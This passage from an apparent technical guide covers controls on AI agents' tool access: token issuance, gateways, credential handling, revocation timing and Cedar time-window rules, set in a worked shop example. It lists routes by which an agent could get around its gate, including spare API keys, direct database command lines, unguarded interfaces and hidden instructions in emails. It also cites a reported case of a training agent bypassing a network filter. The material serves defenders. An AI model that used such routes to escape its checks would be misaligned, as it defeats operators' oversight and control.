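Microsoft's Conditional Access applies rules before an agent makes a call. An agent that needs a file store or an MCP server first requests an access token from Microsoft Entra ID, the company's identity service. Entra ID issues the token only if the agent satisfies the organisation's policies. The service that receives the token validates it and separately determines what the agent may do.

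Each token is valid for only one service, so an agent with three MCP servers typically needs three tokens. The issuer can grant a token for the calendar server and refuse one for the payment server, or refuse all tokens to an agent with a high risk level. It cannot tell a 450-euro refund from a 620-euro one, because it receives neither the tool's name nor the amount.

This arrangement depends on services that accept only these tokens. Many services also accept an API key, a fixed secret that the caller sends with each request. Microsoft states that an agent using an API key bypasses Entra ID's authentication and token issuance, so Conditional Access policies do not apply to that access. A high-risk agent can therefore use a key to reach a service even if the organisation has a strict policy against such agents. This access will not appear in the issuer's log, because the agent requested no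 token.

### What complete coverage takes

An agent can bypass the gate only if it has a network connection to the service, a credential that the service accepts, and an interface that performs the function. Removing any one of these blocks the bypass, but removing more than one is safer because network rules and password clean-ups both have gaps.

The agent's machine should block all outbound connections except those to the gate and the few other services the agent needs, such as its language model. Setting a proxy address in the agent's settings is not enough, because another program on the machine can ignore it and connect directly. The block must also cover non-web traffic, since many databases use their own protocols. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models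 after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

**Spare credentials** can be in configuration files, saved browser logins or environment variables, which are settings a program can read while it runs. Google's tutorial for Agent Gateway puts an API key for the external service into the agent's own environment. The service provides free public statistics, so a leak would do little harm. A payment key in the same place would let any script the agent runs issue refunds if it found a connection outside the gate. The shop should keep such a key with the gate or the MCP server.

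**A second interface** can be the hardest route around the gate to find, because it may use the same host and the same valid credential. For example, Agent Gateway's inbound mode, which controls requests from clients to an agent, can govern Agent Runtime's `query` and `streamQuery` methods but not others such as `asyncQuery`. Google Cloud suggests protecting the remaining methods from within the application or agent. Identity-Aware Proxy does not support the inbound mode, so a builder cannot assume that rules written for outbound calls also apply to inbound ones.

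The shop could create the same problem for itself. If it leaves the old `execute_sql` tool on the server and permits it alongside the narrower ones, the agent can still use that tool to remove a column.

### The dispute over central gateways

A single gateway that receives every call suits the goal of full coverage, but it concentrates traffic in one place. Chandramouli and Butcher (2025) analyse the advantages and disadvantages of different arrangements in the NIST guide *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*. According to Security Boulevard's summary of the guide, *NIST's Guidelines for API Protection* (2025), a shared gateway provides central control and is often easier to introduce, but can create problems of scale and reliability.

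If the gateway refuses calls when its policy engine doesn't answer, a failure of either one cuts the agent off from its tools. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are available 0.999², or about 99.8%, of the time, and the agent would be without its tools for about 86 minutes in a 30-day month. On Agent Runtime, all agents in the same project and region that use an outbound gateway must use the same one, so an outage or a badly written rule can affect all of them.

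Attackers also have more to gain from compromising a central component. SecurityWeek's account of the zero-trust model by Rose and colleagues says the greatest risk of that design is that an attacker with valid credentials or a legitimate user's mistake could compromise the policy engine. As a remedy, it reports monitoring the engine and logging every configuration change.

Decrypting traffic increases the damage that an attacker in control of the gateway could do. The log in Google's tutorial includes the agent's tool calls and its requests to its language model and to the service that stores its sessions. In the shop, those requests could contain customers' emails and addresses. The attacker could read them, and could perhaps alter a tool's result before the agent received it. If its product allows, a company can limit this risk by decrypting traffic to fewer destinations, but the gate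 then can't read the tool names and amounts that its rules need in the traffic that stays encrypted.

A central gateway also has little information about the data behind each service. The shop's gate can check that a refund is for 450 euros and that it is Tuesday morning, but the call doesn't show that order 81734 cost only 80 euros or that the customer already received a refund yesterday. The builder could copy the order records to the gate, but the copy might be out of date, and the gate would become larger and harder to test.

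The usual reply is that services should keep their own permission checks, as Cittadini and colleagues recommended for Google's internal applications. Security Boulevard calls this a hybrid pattern, with authentication at the central gateway and authorization closer to each application. Agent Gateway likewise relies on the destination's own permissions to control access to data.

This reply answers the objection about data, and it limits the damage if someone takes over the gateway. It does little to improve reliability, because a call still has to pass both checks. Also, not every service can perform the gate's checks. A payment provider may have no setting for the shop's office hours, and an order system has no information about the agent's behaviour elsewhere. The shop could sensibly use the gate to enforce limits on hours, risk and the amount of a single refund. The order system should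 refuse any refund larger than what the customer paid, and the database should restrict what each account may change.

### Checking the shop's routes

The shop uses an MCP gateway because its refund rule depends on an argument in the tool call. It also puts a network block around the agent's machine, then lists every other way the agent could produce the same effects.

| Effect | Route around the gate | How the shop closes it |
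|---|---|---|
| Refund | The provider's web API | Keep the key off the agent's machine and block the address |
| Refund | The provider's website, through a browser | Give the agent no login and save none in the browser |
| Database change | The database's command line | Block the connection and remove the password |
| Database change | New program code that alters the database when it goes live | Require an engineer to approve the code |
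| Database change | The hosting company's control panel | Give the agent no account there |
| Reading orders | A nightly export in a shared folder | Deny the agent access to the folder |

The database's command-line client, a program for typing instructions to the database, needs the most attention. It is installed on most servers that run a database. An agent with a shell, a database connection and a password can use it to remove a column at 11:00 on a Tuesday with one command. The Sunday window and the approval rule have no effect, because the command never passes through the gate.

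None of the five positions covers this route reliably. A check in the agent's process might recognise the command but could miss the same instruction inside a script. An outbound gateway for web traffic cannot parse the database's protocol. The MCP gateway receives nothing unless the shell is an MCP tool, and a reverse proxy for web requests is not on the path to the database. A token issuer is not involved if the database accepts a password.

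The shop therefore has to close the route at the database. It configures the database to accept connections only from the MCP server and the engineers' machines, and removes every database password from the agent's machine. The MCP server's account gets only the rights its tools need. If the agent doesn't need a shell, the shop removes the shell too.

Engineers still need the command line, for example to repair the database when the gate is down. They should have personal accounts and should not start the agent on their own laptops, where it could use their connections and saved passwords. An agent that runs on a separate machine under its own account does not have those connections or passwords.

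To test the block, an engineer logs in to the agent's machine under the agent's account and tries each route in the table. The database should refuse the connection even if the engineer enters a valid password, because otherwise the shop is relying on the agent never finding one. The shop repeats the test whenever it adds a tool, a server or a credential.

The shop can also look for routes around the gate that nobody thought of. Each week, someone sets aside the refunds that staff issued by hand and compares the rest of the payment provider's list with the refunds that the gate allowed. A refund with no matching entry reached the provider by another route. The shop can do the same comparison for the database if it turns on the database's log of structural changes.

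## Identities, credentials and how long a decision lasts

The shop's rules name the operations agent, which the gate recognises by the subject of its access token. But one agent can obtain tokens with different subjects, and a rule that names one subject doesn't match the others. A token also stays valid for a while after the issuer approves it, so a service that accepts it may be relying on an hour-old decision.

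### Three subjects for one agent

Microsoft describes three ways for an agent to obtain a token from Entra ID. In the shop, where Lena works in customer service, they would look like this:

| How the agent acts | Subject of the token | Example |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a user | The user | Lena asks the agent to find an order, and it reads the order with her permissions |
| As itself | The agent identity | The agent lists delayed parcels at night, with nobody signed in |
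| Through its own user account | That account | The agent has a mailbox and answers messages like a member of staff |

When the agent works for Lena, it cannot pass her token on to the order system, because Entra ID issued that token for use with the agent. The agent exchanges it for a new token that still names Lena as the subject, and Entra ID evaluates its policies again during the exchange.

An agent that acts as itself has an identity but, according to Microsoft, no credentials of its own. Its blueprint, the template used to create it, acquires the agent's tokens. Anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials could presumably get tokens for every agent made from it.

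In the third pattern, an administrator creates a user account and links it to the agent identity. The account can have a mailbox, a calendar and software licences.

Entra ID matches each policy against the subject, which leaves gaps:

| Policy applies to | Agent acting for a user | Agent acting as itself | Agent using its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| All agent identities | Missed | Covered | Missed |
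| One blueprint | Missed | Covered, if made from that blueprint | Missed |
| All agents acting as users | Missed | Missed | Covered |

An agent's user account can join security groups like an employee's, but a policy for "all users" doesn't include it. Administrators also can't use its group membership to include it in a policy or exclude it from one.

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* therefore lists three policies for stopping all agents. The first blocks agent identities, the second blocks agents' user accounts, and the third blocks people from signing in to agents, which also keeps agents from acting on those people's behalf. These policies can miss some agents built with earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, two Microsoft products for building agents, because those versions may have created agents with ordinary application identities. Those agents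 need a policy for applications.

### Entra allows what no policy blocks

Cedar denies any request that matches no policy. Entra ID, by contrast, allows every token request from an agent identity or an agent's user account when there is no policy, according to Microsoft's security recommendations. An attacker who takes over the agent can therefore get tokens for every service it has permission to use.

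The shop can reverse the default with a policy that blocks all agent identities except those it has reviewed. A new agent then gets no tokens until someone adds it to the exceptions. Agents' user accounts need a second policy of the same kind. Blocking is the only control Microsoft offers for an agent acting as itself, because nobody is present to pass an extra check such as a code sent to a phone.

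A risk rating doesn't restrict an agent's access unless a policy uses it. Without such a policy, Entra ID can record that an agent is at high risk and keep issuing tokens to it.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who has less. Suppose the shop's warehouse staff may read orders but not issue refunds. Tom, who works in the warehouse, asks the operations agent to refund 300 euros to a friend. The agent calls the refund tool under its own identity. It is Tuesday morning, the amount is below the limit and the risk is low, so the gate allows the call, and the friend receives a refund that Tom could not have issued directly.

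To prevent this, the gate needs to identify Tom as well as the agent. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines token exchange, a standard way to keep both identities. A program sends the token issuer a token representing the person it is working for and requests a new one for another service. It can add a second token representing the party that will do the work. The new token can express one of two relationships.

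Under **impersonation**, the new token identifies only Tom, and the service cannot distinguish the agent from him. This stops the refund, because Tom has no right to issue one. But the service also cannot apply the shop's rules for agents, because every call appears to come from a member of staff. If Lena can refund 2,000 euros by hand, an agent impersonating her can too.

Under **delegation**, the token names both. Lena is the subject, and an `act` field identifies the agent as the actor:

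```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://gate.shop.example",
  "exp": 1791281700,
  "sub": "lena@shop.example",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:issue",
  "act": { "sub": "operations-agent" }
}
```

The gate can now require that both parties have permission:

allow(call) = user may do it ∧ agent may do it

Tom's refund fails the first test. A 2,000-euro refund for Lena fails the second, even though she could issue it herself.

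The protocol lets the issuer decide whether a token identifies both parties, so the builder has to inspect a real token before writing this rule. The issuer should also authenticate whoever requests an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

In a longer chain, the MCP server may exchange the agent's token for one that the order system accepts. The server then becomes the current actor, and the agent moves into a nested `act` field. This preserves the history for the log, but under the standard, the order system must not use earlier actors in an access decision. The gate therefore has to enforce any rule about the operations agent, because the agent is still the current actor there.

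Products also record these identities differently. The on-behalf-of request in Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* uses an older type of exchange. It puts the requesting agent in a field called `azp` and the subject in one called `oid`. Auth0, another identity provider, keeps the user as the subject and puts the agent in `act`. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft for a common format, describes the result as inconsistent. A company with two issuers may need to translate their tokens into one format before applying its rules.

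Naming both the user and the agent in the token doesn't help when the instruction comes from someone else. Suppose Lena, who is allowed to issue refunds, asks the agent to work through the morning's emails, and one contains a hidden instruction to refund a stranger's order. The token correctly names Lena and the agent, and both have permission, so no identity check will catch the call, though the limits on amount and hours still apply. At night, when the agent works without a user, the gate can check only the agent's own permissions, so these should be narrower than its daytime permissions.

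### Google's protection against stolen tokens

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. If the agent writes its token to a log file, anyone who can read the file can use the token until it expires. A service can prevent this by also requiring proof that the sender holds a private key. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes how Google does this for agents behind its Agent Gateway:

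1. When the shop deploys the agent, the platform gives it a unique identity in the format of SPIFFE, a framework for identifying programs across systems. The agent also receives a certificate that represents this identity. The platform creates a private key and a matching public key in a store called an identity pool.
2. The platform issues the agent an access token bound to the certificate. Inside the token is an encrypted proof of possession, created when the agent received its identity.
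3. The agent connects to the gateway with mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS only the server presents a certificate, while in mutual TLS the client presents one as well. Context-Aware Access, Google's enforcement service, checks that the token belongs to the agent's certificate. A thief with a copied token fails here.
4. The gateway checks whether the access rules permit the request.
5. The mutual TLS connection ends at the gateway, so the Google service behind it cannot check the agent's certificate. The gateway therefore has Identity-Aware Proxy generate another proof of possession and sends it on with the request.
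6. Context-Aware Access verifies that the same private key produced both proofs. Only then can the agent use the service.

Steps 5 and 6 use Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a protocol based on the standard RFC 9449. The gateway decrypts traffic in order to read it, so agents that connect through it need DPoP as a second proof in addition to mutual TLS. Without the gateway, agents connect to Google's services directly and mutual TLS is enough.

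This design makes a copied token useless outside the environment where the agent runs. It offers little protection against someone who controls the agent inside that environment, because that person can send requests with the right certificate. The second proof also comes from the gateway's side, so it would probably not expose an attacker who had taken over the gateway. The procedure covers Google Cloud's own interfaces, so the shop would still depend on an ordinary secret with its payment provider unless that provider supported a similar check.

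The protection is on by default, but a customer can switch it off with one environment variable, for instance to let agents share tokens:

```text
GOOGLE_API_PREVENT_AGENT_TOKEN_SHARING_FOR_GCP_SERVICES=False
```

Anyone judging such a deployment should search its configuration for this line.

### Gateways that hold the credential

Where a service accepts only an API key, the gate can keep the key and attach it to each request it allows.

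Tuskira, a security company, offers an open-source gateway for AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway*, the agent sends a gateway key with each request, along with the name of a profile, which lists permitted tools. The gateway checks the key, then whether the profile includes the requested tool. If both checks pass, the gateway takes the service's real credential from an encrypted store and adds it to the outgoing request.

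The gateway key is itself a bearer secret, and a leak can do more damage if the operator has not tied the key to a profile, because the caller can then name any profile in a request header. Suppose the shop has a "support" profile that can only read orders and a "maintenance" profile that can change the database. Someone who finds the support agent's key could write "maintenance" in the header and get the database tools. If the key were tied to the support profile, they could only read orders. The shop should test this by sending a request with the support key and the maintenance profile, which the gateway should refuse.

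Help Net Security also notes that the demonstration setup stores the text of requests to the language model and its responses, up to 1 MiB each. The shop would need to turn this storage off or protect it. The supplied configuration also lets the gateway connect to the machine it runs on. Tuskira tells users to remove that permission on shared systems.

OneCLI, also open source, gives agents placeholder keys and replaces them with the real ones at the gateway, so software that expects a key still works. *Credentials & Connections*, documentation from the access-control company Permit.io, describes a gateway that obtains temporary credentials for Amazon's cloud and signs the agent's requests with them. The gateway therefore holds no long-lived Amazon key that someone could steal.

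Because the gateway holds the keys to many services, an attacker who compromises it can get them all at once. The services' own logs also become less informative. If five agents share one payment key, the provider's log can't show which of them issued a refund, so the shop has to check the gateway's log. But the shop can cut an agent off by deleting its gateway key. The agent's next call then fails because it has no payment key of its own.

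### Checking at issue and checking at every call

Entra ID evaluates its policies when it issues or refreshes a token. A gate like the shop's evaluates them at every call.

| | Check at token issue | Check at every call |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for 600 calls in an hour | 1, with a 60-minute token | 600 |
| Age of the decision when a call arrives | Up to the token's lifetime | Usually well under a second |
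| Effect of an outage | Existing tokens work until they expire | Calls stop if the gate fails closed |
| Services covered | All that accept only the issuer's tokens | Only those behind the gate |

Checking conditions only when a token is issued adds little overhead and keeps working through short outages, which is presumably why identity systems settled on it. However, it misses any change in those conditions during the token's life.

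Suppose a token issuer enforced the shop's Sunday window, and the database tools accepted any valid token without checking whether the window was open. At 03:55 UTC the agent requests a token. The window closes at 04:00, so the issuer grants one for the usual 60 minutes. At 04:30 the agent uses it to add a column. The server checks the token's signature, the service it names and its expiry time. All three checks pass, so the server changes the database half an hour after the window closed. It would accept further changes until the token expired at 04:55.

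For a token issued at time t with lifetime L, and a window that closes at time c, the overrun is:

overrun = max(0, t + L − c)

A token issued at 03:55 with a 60-minute lifetime expires at 04:55, 55 minutes after the window closes at 04:00. A token issued just before closing time has the longest overrun, nearly the full hour. If the agent always holds a token and refreshes it at random times relative to the window, the average overrun is half the lifetime, or 30 minutes.

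If the gate checks every call, it refuses a call at 04:30 because that time is outside the window. The token is still valid, but the gate uses it only to identify the caller. A long job that the agent starts at 03:59 can still run past the end of the window, because the gate makes its decision when the call arrives.

### Remedies when a service checks only the token

Not every service can sit behind the shop's gate. For the others, the shop can try to reduce the overrun through the token itself.

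**Shorter token lifetimes** limit the overrun directly. With a five-minute lifetime, the token from 03:55 expires at 04:00, and no token outlives the window by more than five minutes. Jones and colleagues' example of an exchange returns a token that lasts 60 seconds. Shorter lifetimes also increase traffic and dependence on the issuer. Twenty agents that each use three services need 60 tokens an hour at a 60-minute lifetime and 720 at five minutes. With five-minute tokens, an outage at the issuer stops the agents within five minutes. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and concluded that they made its services less reliable and worse to use without removing the risk. That experience came from people using programs such as Outlook. The inconvenience may matter less for an agent, which has no user waiting at a login screen, but the load and the outages remain.

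**An expiry capped at the window's end** removes the overrun for a window known in advance. The issuer sets:

expiry = min(t + L, c)

A token requested at 03:20 would then last 40 minutes, and one requested at 03:55 would last five. The issuer needs access to the shop's maintenance schedule, which many issuers may not support. The agent also needs a separate token for database work, because if the capped token also covered reading orders, the agent would needlessly lose that access at 04:00. The cap is based on the schedule when the token is issued, so if an engineer cancels the maintenance at 03:10, a token issued at 03:05 still works until 04:00.

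**Asking the issuer about each token** catches such changes. OAuth, the family of standards behind most of these tokens, defines an introspection endpoint where a service can look up a token's current status. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an article accompanying a white paper from the security firm ERNW, notes that Entra ID doesn't offer one. Microsoft's stated reason is that it would add a round trip to every request. OAuth also defines a revocation endpoint, but calling it informs only the issuer. A service that validates signed tokens itself never contacts the issuer, so it would keep accepting the revoked token.

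**Notifying services of changes** avoids the constant lookups. Under Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), Entra ID notifies participating services of important account changes. If an administrator revokes a user's sessions, the service refuses the user's next request even if the token hasn't expired, and prompts the client software to fetch a new one. Entra ID reevaluates its policies before issuing the new token. Services can also enforce network location rules themselves, so they reject tokens used from forbidden addresses.

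CAE doesn't revoke the token issued at 03:55 when the maintenance window ends, because the end of a window isn't one of the events on Microsoft's list. Those events are the deletion or disabling of an account, a changed password, newly enabled multifactor authentication, an administrator's revocation and a high user risk. CAE can also make the overrun longer, because Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours on the theory that events will end them when necessary. A 28-hour token issued at 03:55 on Sunday expires at 07:55 on Monday. The shop should use CAE to protect against compromised accounts and enforce its hours some other way.

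CAE is based on the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), an OpenID standard within the Shared Signals Framework. These standards let an issuer and the services that rely on it report security changes to each other as they happen. A gate that received such events could refuse an agent as soon as the issuer disabled it. The gate would still have to store the events and check every call against them, but it would not have to query the issuer. Microsoft's version is closed to the shop's gate. Insinuator found no public interface through which an outside service could join. The nearest substitute is Global Secure Access, Microsoft's network service, which protects the token for the network connection and so indirectly protects the services behind it.

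Applied to the 03:55 token, the remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Works until | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None, 60-minute token | 04:55 | None |
| Five-minute token | 04:00 | Twelve times as many token requests |
| Expiry capped at the window's end | 04:00 | The issuer must know the windows; separate tokens |
| CAE with a 28-hour token | 07:55 on Monday, unless a listed event occurs | Updated clients and services |
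| Time check at every call | The gate refuses from 04:00 | The gate must be on the path and available |

### How long revocation takes

Access often continues for a while after an administrator revokes it. In Entra ID, "revoke sessions" cancels refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens. An existing access token without Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) usually keeps working until it expires. Microsoft gives the default lifetime as one hour, and Insinuator reports a delay of up to 90 minutes.

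Insinuator measured the delay for services with CAE. The testers triggered each of eight documented events three times per service and sent a request every ten seconds until the service refused one.

| Change | Delay documented by Microsoft | Delay measured by Insinuator |
|---|---|---|
| Critical account event, SharePoint and Teams | Up to 15 minutes | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds |
| Critical account event, Exchange | Up to 15 minutes | Often up to 5 minutes |
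| Critical account event, Microsoft Graph | Up to 15 minutes | A few seconds to several minutes |
| High user risk | Up to 15 minutes | Often 2 to 5 minutes |
| Forbidden network address | Instant | 0 seconds in every test |
| Changed policy or group membership | Up to one day; two hours in some cases | Not reported |

With three runs per combination, the measurements show typical behaviour but don't establish an upper limit, so a shop that plans for emergencies should use Microsoft's 15 minutes. The last row matters most for ordinary administration. If the shop moves Lena out of the refunds group at 09:00, a service that relies on copied group data might not apply the change until the next morning. For urgent cases, Microsoft advises revoking the user's sessions as well.

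Restoring access after a revocation also takes time. When an administrator re-enables a disabled account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. A false alarm at 09:00 could therefore keep an agent out of its mailbox until about 09:40.

CAE also covered few of the Microsoft services in Insinuator's test. The testers requested tokens for hundreds of services, and 33 of the 740 tokens they could read were marked as supporting CAE. Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys, did not support it. The client chooses whether to request a CAE token, so someone with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary token instead, unless Entra ID has tied the refresh token to a device. Only 7 of the 33 services issued tokens with the extended lifetime, which limits the harm from the 28-hour rule.

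Coverage is narrower still for agents. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes a feature for programs that sign in as themselves. Developers have to opt in, and the feature supports only requests to Microsoft Graph. It reacts when an administrator disables or deletes the program's identity or when the identity's risk becomes high. The page covers the identities of a company's own applications and doesn't mention agent identities, so a builder should test whether an agent's token stops working after these events. The test is more important because Microsoft gives programs with this feature tokens that last 24 hours.

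An administrator can also trigger the revocation by hand. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that flags an application's identity as compromised. Entra ID then revokes the application's access if its tokens carry the CAE mark. The administrator also needs a policy that blocks risky applications, because otherwise the application may sign in again and get a new token.

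### Cutting off the shop's agent

If an engineer suspects that an attacker controls the operations agent, the quickest response is to add a forbid rule at the gate, which takes effect on the first call after the policy engine loads it. The rule has to cover calls made with the agent's identity, with its user account, or with any token that names the agent as acting for someone else. If the rule covered only the agent's identity, the attacker could still act through a token that a user such as Lena had delegated to the agent.

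The engineer then disables the agent identity in Entra ID so it can't get new tokens, and deletes the agent's gateway key. Services that the agent can reach without the gate are still exposed. If they check tokens on their own and the last token was issued at 02:09, they stay exposed until 03:09 with a 60-minute token lifetime, or 03:39 with a 90-minute lifetime. To end access sooner, the engineer has to remove the agent's permissions at each service, which works only if the service checks permissions on every request.

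According to Jones and colleagues, exchanging a token creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so revoking Lena's original token doesn't automatically revoke the one the agent received in exchange. Some issuers may revoke the new token too, but the standard doesn't require it.

Disabling the identity also leaves its permissions in place. Microsoft warns that if someone enables it again, by mistake or on purpose, every permission returns without a new approval. The shop should therefore remove the permissions while it investigates, then grant them again one at a time.

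## Writing a time window

A gate that checks every call can grant and revoke a permission to the second. But it enforces the hours written in the rule, which may not be the hours its author intended. Even cloud providers' documentation contains example rules that are wrong by an hour or more.

### What each kind of window protects against

| Kind | Example in the shop | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
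| Fixed date range | A discount tool that works only in February | A permission that outlives its purpose |
| Recurring window | Refunds on weekdays from 09:00 to 17:00 | Actions while nobody is watching |
| Expiring grant | Access to an export tool for four hours after an engineer grants it | A permission that everyone forgets to remove |
| Freeze | No database changes over the Black Friday weekend | Collisions with other work |

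Oracle's *Restricting Access to Resources Based on Time Frame* recommends limiting access to office hours because this makes it harder for an attacker to make changes when nobody would notice. Permissions can also last too long because someone forgets to remove them. Google Cloud's *Configure temporary access* describes a fictional company whose administrators grant engineers emergency access and remove it by hand. An end date would make that access lapse automatically.

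None of these conditions limits what the agent does while the window is open. The shop's office hours cover 40 of the 168 hours in a week, but an attacker doesn't have to pick an hour at random. An email with a hidden instruction can arrive at 11:00 on a Tuesday, when refunds are open. The refund window therefore protects the shop only about as well as staff watch refunds during the day. Most engineers are asleep while the Sunday window is open, so the shop needs someone on call.

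The formal study of such rules goes back to temporal role-based access control, a model that Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari published in 2001. Role-based systems give permissions to roles, such as "night nurse", and assign people to those roles. The 2001 model lets a system enable and disable a role at recurring times. One change can also trigger another. For example, enabling the night doctor's role can enable the night nurse's. A generalized version by Joshi, Bertino, Latif and Ghafoor (2005) adds time limits on a person's membership of a role and their use of it, so it covers expiring grants.

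### The shop's hours in Cedar

AWS's gateway gives each rule the current time as `context.system.now`. This value is in UTC, and the policy engine does not convert time zones, according to *Time-based 政策支持*, the Chinese edition of AWS's guide to time rules. In Cedar, `datetime()` represents an instant and `duration()` a length of time. The function `.toTime()` returns the time elapsed since midnight, which a rule can compare with `duration("8h")` to check whether it is before or after 08:00.

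This rule opens the database window on two Sundays in October 2026:

```text
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"OrderDb___add_column",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when {
  (context.system.now >= datetime("2026-10-11T02:00:00Z") &&
   context.system.now <  datetime("2026-10-11T04:00:00Z")) ||
  (context.system.now >= datetime("2026-10-18T02:00:00Z") &&
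   context.system.now <  datetime("2026-10-18T04:00:00Z"))
};
```

The real rule would also name the operations agent as the principal. The rule lists dates because Cedar has no function that returns the day of the week. Cedar's *datetime extension* (2024), the proposal that added dates to the language, explains that the designers wanted to model every feature formally and analyze policies automatically, and that time zones and leap years would have made both much harder. Cedar also has no clock, so the calling application passes in the time.

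An application that runs Cedar itself can also pass in the day of the week, but AWS's guide to time rules documents no such value for its gateway. OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Time Extensions Version 1.0* adds a data type for days of the week to XACML, an older standard for access rules.

The refund rule needs weekdays too, and it has to follow Berlin time. Germany changes its clocks on a Sunday, so every working week has a single offset from UTC. The shop can therefore write one block for each week:

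```text
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when {
  context.input.amount_eur <= 500 && (
    (context.system.now >= datetime("2026-10-19T00:00:00Z") &&
     context.system.now <  datetime("2026-10-24T00:00:00Z") &&
     context.system.now.toTime() >= duration("7h") &&
     context.system.now.toTime() <  duration("15h")) ||
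    (context.system.now >= datetime("2026-10-26T00:00:00Z") &&
     context.system.now <  datetime("2026-10-31T00:00:00Z") &&
     context.system.now.toTime() >= duration("8h") &&
     context.system.now.toTime() <  duration("16h"))
  )
};
```

A short script can generate a year of these blocks, leaving out public holidays. If nobody reruns it before the last block ends, the gate will then refuse all refunds, which is inconvenient but safe.

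The script that grants a temporary permission can calculate the end time and write it into the rule. If an engineer grants four hours of access at 12:10 UTC on 13 October, the condition is `context.system.now < datetime("2026-10-13T16:10:00Z")`. Cedar can also calculate a grant's age from a stored start time, as in the proposal's example of letting a user view a photo for a week after its creation. This is awkward if the start time arrives as text in a token, because Cedar's validator accepts `datetime()` only with a date written out in the policy.

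AWS can also generate a rule from a sentence. Its example, "Allow refunds only during business hours 9am to 5pm UTC", produces a permit rule that checks only the hour. The rule allows refunds on Sundays because the sentence doesn't mention days of the week. Another permit rule could also still allow refunds outside those hours, despite the word "only".

### A freeze belongs in a deny rule

Suppose the shop wants no changes to its database structure from Friday 27 November to Monday 30 November 2026, its busiest weekend. The Sunday window on the 29th falls inside the freeze, so an engineer leaves that date out of the permit rule above.

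But in October a colleague added another permit rule for a migration project. This rule lets the agent add columns at any hour until the end of the year. AWS evaluates each Cedar rule independently, and one matching permit rule is enough to allow a request. At 03:00 UTC on the 29th, the Sunday rule doesn't match but the migration rule does, so the agent changes the database during the freeze.

Let P₁ be the Sunday rule without its hours, W the condition that its window is open, P₂ the migration rule and F the condition that the freeze is on. With the freeze written as a gap in the Sunday window, the result is:

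allow = (P₁ ∧ W) ∨ P₂

With the freeze written as a forbid rule, it is:

allow = ((P₁ ∧ W) ∨ P₂) ∧ ¬F

The second formula is false throughout the freeze, whatever permissions anyone has added. The rule looks like this:

```text
forbid(
  principal,
  action in [
    AgentCore::Action::"OrderDb___add_column",
    AgentCore::Action::"OrderDb___remove_column"
  ],
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
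)
when {
  context.system.now >= datetime("2026-11-26T23:00:00Z") &&
  context.system.now <  datetime("2026-11-30T23:00:00Z")
};
```

The times are midnight in Berlin, which is 23:00 UTC in winter.

The migration rule also cancels the Sunday window's restriction on every other day of the week. To prevent that, the shop can add a `forbid` rule with an `unless` clause that describes its regular hours, but it must keep the permit rule as well. Pomerium's *Zero Fundamentals*, a tutorial for another identity-aware proxy, takes a similar approach and denies access at weekends and after 5 p.m. on weekdays. A shop that copied those hours would need another ban for the early morning, because the 5 p.m. ban ends at midnight and would not block a request at 03:00 on a Tuesday.

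Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation, such as a calculation that exceeds the permitted range. This is more dangerous for a forbid rule, which can let a call through when ignored, than for a permit rule, where the error can only cause a refusal. A rule that enforces a freeze should therefore compare the current time with dates written into the rule and do no arithmetic.

If nobody knows when the freeze will end, leaving out the time condition and deleting the rule afterwards is safer, because a ban that expires too early lets the agent interfere with whatever the freeze was protecting. The drawback is that the ban holds up work if someone forgets to delete it. Engineers who must repair the database during the freeze use their own accounts, so the agent's ban needs no exception for them.

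### Daylight saving time

| Berlin time | UTC in winter | UTC in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 08:00 | 07:00 |
| 17:00 | 16:00 | 15:00 |

Suppose the shop had written its refund hours in summer as 07:00 to 15:00 UTC and never changed them. After the clocks go back on 25 October 2026, the rule would allow refunds from 08:00 to 16:00 in Berlin. The proxy would allow a refund at 08:15, before the office opens, and block one at 16:30, while staff are still at work. A rule written in UTC for winter hours would be an hour late all summer.

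Writing the offset into the date doesn't solve this, because Cedar accepts `datetime("2026-10-26T09:00:00+0100")` but converts it to UTC and keeps no record of the zone. The proposal for dates suggests passing the current offset in with each request and shifting the clock by that amount. This works if the gate looks up the offset, which again requires an application that runs Cedar itself.

A shop that doesn't want to maintain a list can allow refunds only from 08:00 to 15:00 UTC, which is within office hours all year. In Berlin that is 09:00 to 16:00 in winter and 10:00 to 17:00 in summer. The agent can issue refunds for one hour less each day, but nobody has to edit the rule in October and March.

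The database window avoids the problem because the shop defined it in UTC. A window from 02:00 to 04:00 Berlin time would last only one hour on the last Sunday in March, when the clocks jump from 02:00 to 03:00, so a migration planned for two hours would run out of time. On the last Sunday in October, the window would last three hours because the hour from 02:00 to 03:00 happens twice.

### Midnight and the last second

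A window from 22:00 to 02:00 needs "or". The condition "at or after 22:00 and before 02:00" is never true, because no time of day satisfies both halves. In a permit rule this mistake blocks everything, so someone soon complains. In a forbid rule it blocks nothing, and everyone may assume that the ban works. The correct test is:

```text
context.system.now.toTime() >= duration("22h") ||
context.system.now.toTime() <  duration("2h")
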